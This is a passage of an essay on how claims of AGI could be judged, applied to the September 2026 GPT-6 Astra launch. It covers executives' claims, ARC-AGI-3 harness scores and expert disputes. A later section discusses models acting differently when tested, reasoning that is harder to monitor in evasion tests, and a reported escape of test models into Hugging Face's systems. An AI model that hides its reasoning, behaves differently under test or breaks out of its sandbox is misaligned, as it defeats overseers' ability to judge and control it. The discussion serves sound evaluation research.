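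A contract is different because one side's loss is often the other's gain. If ending the revenue share payments early would have cost Microsoft about as much as ending them late would have cost OpenAI, C₁ and C₂ were roughly equal and the threshold was about 50 percent. Civil courts in many countries similarly ask whether a claim is more likely true than not. The chemists' "beyond reasonable doubt" comes from criminal law, where convicting an innocent person is considered much worse than acquitting a guilty one.

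When a declaration of AGI would trigger a safety measure, a missed declaration may do far more harm than a false one. The threshold should then be low, but how low depends on the measure. Extra security for a model's files is fairly cheap, so a 10 percent chance that the system is AGI might justify it. Shutting the system down would cost its users and developer much more, so a government could reasonably demand stronger evidence.

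A single AGI verdict may therefore not serve all these uses. A panel that waited until it was 90 percent sure would be too slow for safety, and one that declared AGI at 10 percent confidence would give companies a marketing claim that was probably false. The panel could instead publish its evidence and a rough level of confidence, and each contract or law could specify in advance the level at which it takes effect.

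A company may want the panel to say yes when it is selling a product and no when a regulator is deciding whether to restrict that product. Published levels would also make it harder to argue for both, because the company would have to use the same assessment each time. Governments, in turn, should explain the consequences of a low threshold before the first false alarm. If they act whenever the probability reaches 10 percent, about nine in ten of the systems that only just reach it will turn out not to be AGI.

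## Applying the safeguards to the AGI claim of September 2026

OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on Thursday 3 September 2026. By Sunday night, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had both linked it to the arrival of AGI. No procedure like the chemists' existed for such a claim, but we can check how far the claim would have got through one.

### What Brockman and Huang said

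Brockman hedged nearly all his claims about AGI. Forlini's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (2026) reports that he told the launch press briefing "It's not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era" and said it would be reasonable to call Astra the first AGI. He expected that in a couple of years people would date the creation of AGI to about this time. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) quotes him as adding, "I think it might be about this model." According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. He closed the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era."

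Brockman was less specific before the launch, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. He said that "we're into the AGI era now", but also that OpenAI was going to cross most people's threshold for AGI around this point: "maybe it was the previous model, maybe it's Astra, maybe it's the next model".

OpenAI itself made no formal declaration. Its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, called Astra the world's most intelligent model and listed about 40 test results, but did not call it AGI. Android Authority also reported that the AGI claim was not the company's official position. When a reporter asked Brockman whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". In *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, Siegler quotes this exchange from The New Stack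 and takes it to mean that AGI has become a marketing term. Sam Altman had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast.

On 6 September, Huang congratulated OpenAI on Astra and wrote on X that "AGI has arrived", without the earlier hedges. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that he was replying to the head of Crusoe, who had called Abilene, Texas, "the birthplace of AGI". Crusoe built OpenAI's data centre there. In the same post, Huang wrote that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips and that 400,000 more were on the way. Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February. Huang could still be right, but he had an obvious financial interest in the claim.

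The September claim was also Jensen Huang's second such announcement of the year. In March he had said that "AGI has already been achieved" (Kahn, 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*). According to TechSpot, he based the March claim on the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw. AGI can't have arrived in both March and September unless he changed his criterion in between.

### The AGI Society's comparison

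The AGI Society published its assessment on 10 September. It found that neither man had specified a definition, a test or a threshold for the evidence, so it compared the public evidence about Astra with tests and frameworks that researchers had proposed over the decades.

The tests the society included measure very different things. Turing's imitation game tests conversation. To pass the Lovelace test, a machine has to create something its designers can't explain. Nilsson's employment test concerns the jobs people do for pay, and Wozniak's coffee test requires a machine to make coffee in an unfamiliar home. The society also included attempts at a general measure, such as Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI, which separates how broad a system's abilities are from how good they are.

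The society found that Astra's results provided evidence on several of the proposed dimensions of general intelligence, but that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on others. For the imitation game and the Lovelace test, the society listed only "prior GPT evidence", which came from earlier models. Astra couldn't take the coffee test without a robot. Because there was no generally accepted test for AGI, even a complete set of results would not have settled whether Astra qualified.

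The society also refused to credit Astra with the Navier–Stokes proof, because a different model had found it. An AGI panel would need the same rule, or a company could combine the best results of several systems and present them as evidence of one general intelligence.

### Two scores for one model

The most cited evidence came from ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple turn-based games with no instructions. A player has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, had about 500 members of the public play the games. It scores an AI system partly by how few moves the system needs compared with those players.

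ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results with two harnesses. The standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface, and a model retains only the notes it writes. The other harness uses OpenAI's features to keep the model's reasoning between requests and to condense long histories. ARC Prize ran both at six levels of reasoning effort, four of which are shown here.

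| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness that keeps the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored far higher at the lowest setting when its reasoning was kept than at the highest setting when it was not. The higher score also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

OpenAI had explained the likely reason in July, after its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol did badly. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. Changing both settings raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent.

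There is a good case for the higher score. OpenAI uses the same settings in its products, and the settings contain no hints about the games. The people who set the human baseline presumably remembered what they were thinking a move earlier. ARC Prize argues for the lower score on the grounds that every model faces the same conditions and that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under them. Deciding what to remember is also arguably part of intelligence.

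A judge can't choose between the harnesses by comparing scores, because the harnesses measure different things. Depending on the pass mark, the choice may not matter. OpenAI estimated in July that the average human tester would score 48 percent on the public games, because people waste moves too. Astra would probably pass with either harness if the pass mark were the average person's score, though its scores come from a different set of games, but it would pass with only one if it had to solve nearly everything efficiently. A panel therefore has to choose the harness and the pass mark together.

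The panel also has to compare scores obtained with the same harness. OpenAI's launch table put Astra's 99.9 percent next to Sol's 7.8 percent, but only Sol's score came from the standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the publication had repeated this comparison, and gives the fair one as 62.7 percent for Astra against 7.8 percent for Sol, which is still a huge improvement.

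A result from Strands Agents casts more doubt on treating 99.9 percent as a sign of AGI. Its developers reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which has a standard score of about 30 percent, reached 99.95 percent with their harness. They were testing their own product, but if the result holds, a near-perfect score doesn't distinguish Astra from a rival model that was already available.

ARC Prize did not claim that Astra was AGI. When it launched the test, it warned that a near-perfect score would not prove a system was AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life.

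### The experts who disagreed

Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that he would be amazed if Astra matched all human cognitive abilities. He expected people to find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Such failures would count heavily against Astra under a definition that requires the full range of human abilities, but much less under OpenAI's charter, since a system could fail at many tasks that children find easy and still outperform people at most paid work.

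Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney objected to the definitions. What counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. OpenAI's other definition, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", doesn't specify which humans, at what, or with which tools. She did not believe that Astra had achieved AGI, because there was no stable definition to judge it by. But the lack of a stable definition is a better reason to say that nobody can tell whether Astra had achieved AGI than to say that it hadn't.

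Ben Goertzel, who helped establish AGI as a research field, had been using Astra. He told Musser that it only did faster what he could do on his own, and that it lacked a creative spark. A system that speeds up an expert's work is still valuable, so his complaint counts more against the AGI claim under some definitions than others.

Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, by the analyst firm Forrester, agrees that Huang's post was closer to marketing than measurement, but accuses the critics of changing their criteria. Marcus had helped develop one definition of AGI, but then based his argument on his list of ten tasks, some of which Forrester thinks would require superintelligence. Forrester's criticism is fair, because critics should choose a criterion in advance and keep to it, as claimants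 should.

### The claim at each step

The procedure would have stopped at the start, because OpenAI made no explicit claim. Brockman's remark, "might be about this model", is like a laboratory's report of a candidate for a new element, which the chemists don't treat as a claim. Huang made an explicit claim, but about another company's product, so he had no test logs to hand over. Only OpenAI could have made a proper claim, by naming a version of Astra, a harness and a definition.

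OpenAI did something similar for cybersecurity when it formally announced that Astra had reached the "critical" threshold in its Preparedness Framework, the company's written policy on dangerous abilities. A model at this threshold can potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. As a result, OpenAI restricted access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities. The company was judging itself, but it named a model, used a written threshold and gave a definite answer, none of which it did for AGI.

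Several criteria existed before Astra did, including the definition in OpenAI's charter. OpenAI could have picked one and turned it into specific tests before it saw Astra's results. The AGI Society could have endorsed a definition in advance, which would have bound the critics as well.

The evidence was extensive but unsettled. Most of OpenAI's published results compare Astra with other AI models, although both of the company's definitions of AGI compare AI with people. Some of the numbers also changed after publication. Forlini (2026) compared archived copies of the launch post in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* and found that Astra's reported hallucination rate, a measure of false statements, went from 4.2 to 2 percent and back within about a day. A rival's mathematics score fell by nearly ten points and then partly recovered. OpenAI said that scores vary by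 a few points between runs and that it had made corrections to give its best estimates.

Not all the changes favoured Astra, so they are weak evidence of manipulation, but a panel can't judge a record that keeps changing. It would also need more detail. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Forlini that OpenAI's technical report on Astra didn't even give the number of questions in the hallucination test. OpenAI could easily have supplied that number, along with a dated list of corrections.

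OpenAI also reported the highest score across effort levels. This made little difference for ARC-AGI-3 with the reasoning kept, because all six scores were between 96.7 and 99.9 percent. With the standard harness, the scores ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 percent, so a reader would need to see all of them.

OpenAI took one precaution that a panel would ask for. It was concerned that Astra might have seen old software flaws in training, so it built a new version of ExploitBench, a hacking test, from flaws discovered in the previous three months. Astra scored 100 percent on the original and 39 percent on the new version. Earlier exposure may explain part of the drop, but the new problems may just be harder.

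Independent repetition worked best of the steps. ARC Prize ran both harnesses itself and published the costs as well as the scores. Artificial Analysis, another outside tester, gave Astra 61 points on its general index, about the same as its predecessor, Sol, and roughly five points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Anyone who considers Astra the first AGI has to explain why a broad independent test barely distinguished it from Sol. However, outsiders could not repeat OpenAI's internal tests, which the company could have let an independent laboratory run in confidence.

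The US government had also reviewed Astra before its release, but under a voluntary framework whose details are not public. Brockman declined to explain the process to Forlini. Because outsiders cannot see what the government tested, the review offers little support for a public claim about AGI.

The claim had no challenge period. Brockman spoke when only a limited set of organisations had access to Astra, and Huang declared victory three days later. Critics responded quickly, but nobody at OpenAI had to answer them. OpenAI could have invited outside testing for a few months before its president mentioned AGI. Waiting would have meant less publicity in a week when Anthropic, Google and Meta were also announcing new models.

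Finally, nobody had the authority to rule on the claim. The panel in the Microsoft contract had lost its role, ARC Prize declined to call Astra AGI, and the AGI Society had no mandate that the companies recognised. Governments were not ruling on such claims either. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) notes that the US framework expressly rules out approving models in advance, and the European Commission's powers to evaluate a model begin only once it is on the market. Scientific societies could have appointed a panel without asking the companies, but the panel would have needed OpenAI's cooperation to see the logs.

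If OpenAI had made a formal claim under its charter, such a panel should probably have answered "not yet, because nobody has compared Astra with people across most kinds of paid work". A regulator deciding on precautions could reasonably have acted on weaker evidence.

### A system that may behave differently under test

Testing may change how an AI model behaves, unlike the decay of an atom of element 113, because the test is part of the model's input. If the model can tell a test from ordinary work, it might follow rules more carefully than usual or perform below its ability. A judge would then learn how the model behaves in tests, not what it does or can do in ordinary work.

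One way to look for this is to read the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. OpenAI found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than Sol's in tests that explicitly asked the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI says this is because Astra has more control over what it writes on simple tasks and can solve problems in fewer written steps. Astra still seems to struggle to hide the reasoning that complex tasks require. Because these tests asked for evasion, they don't show that Astra concealed anything in its other tests. But a judge who relied on written reasoning would have had weaker evidence about Astra than about Sol.

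The choice of harness makes this worse. ARC Prize can read the notes that Astra carries forward with the standard harness, but not the reasoning that it keeps with the other one. A judge who accepts the 99.9 percent score therefore knows less about how the model achieved it.

A model may also act on the world outside the test. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from their closed environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI then built a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible hacking task and records whether it goes beyond its permitted target. Without OpenAI's usual safeguards, Sol went beyond the target 48 percent of the time and Astra never did.

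That is a striking improvement if Astra behaves the same way everywhere. But Astra may have scored zero because it respects limits in general, or because it has learned to respect them in situations that resemble this test. A judge can't tell which is true from the score alone.

Sometimes the problem is that a company tests one version of a model and releases another. In 2025 Meta denied reports that it had inflated the scores of its Llama 4 model by testing an internal version. Its former chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, later admitted that the company had "fudged" the results, according to Forlini. OpenAI discloses that its test setup may give slightly different answers from ChatGPT, and it ran some of the hacking tests without the safeguards in the public version.

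A panel could deal with different versions of a model by testing the one customers use. To find out whether the model detects when it is being tested, the panel could mix its own tasks into customers' ordinary work, with their consent, and compare the results with those from formal tests. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has also suggested monitoring a model's activations, the internal signals it uses to produce words. Only the developer can give a panel this access, and the method would also need testing.

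### Why one success can't show general ability

No single result can establish that a system has general ability, because the claim covers a whole range of tasks. By contrast, one atom can establish a new element, and one valid proof settles a theorem. Walsh thinks the "general" in AGI probably means there will never be a single test for it. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus similarly accuse those who announce AGI of confusing high benchmark scores with real-world flexibility.

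Astra's results are very uneven. The table gives some of the scores from OpenAI's launch post, alongside the best score the post listed for any other model.

| Test | What it covers | Astra | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Very hard mathematics | 97.6% | 87.8% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Coding | 57.9% | 55.8% |
| AutomationBench | Professional work | 41.4% | 31.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Expert questions in many subjects | 57.2% | 65.0% |
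| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A mixture of tests | 61.2 | 65.7 |

The percentages aren't comparable between rows, because the tests differ in difficulty. But someone who saw only the mathematics results would get a very different impression from someone who saw only the last two rows. A new model can also get worse at some tasks. According to The Next Web, Artificial Analysis found that Astra was better than Sol at long knowledge-work tasks but worse at banking support and some scientific programming.

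A panel can test a claim about a range of work by sampling from it. Suppose it lists the kinds of paid work, weights them by economic value and draws 100 at random. If the system outperforms people at 60 of them, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or about 5 percentage points. The true share is probably between 50 and 70 percent, which is only just enough to support "most". A result of 55 out of 100 would be inconclusive, but 550 out of 1,000 would be fairly convincing.

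The random draw is essential. OpenAI's 40 or so results can't serve as a random sample, because the company chose the tests and several measure closely related skills (five are about hacking).

Sampling would also make Brockman's vagueness about the date seem more reasonable. He told reporters that AGI had come in bits and pieces, not in the one big moment he had once expected. If a system's share of the work rises gradually from one model to the next, there may be no clear moment when it passes half, and "the previous model, Astra or the next" could be an honest answer. To narrow down the date, a panel would have to give all three models the same sample of work.
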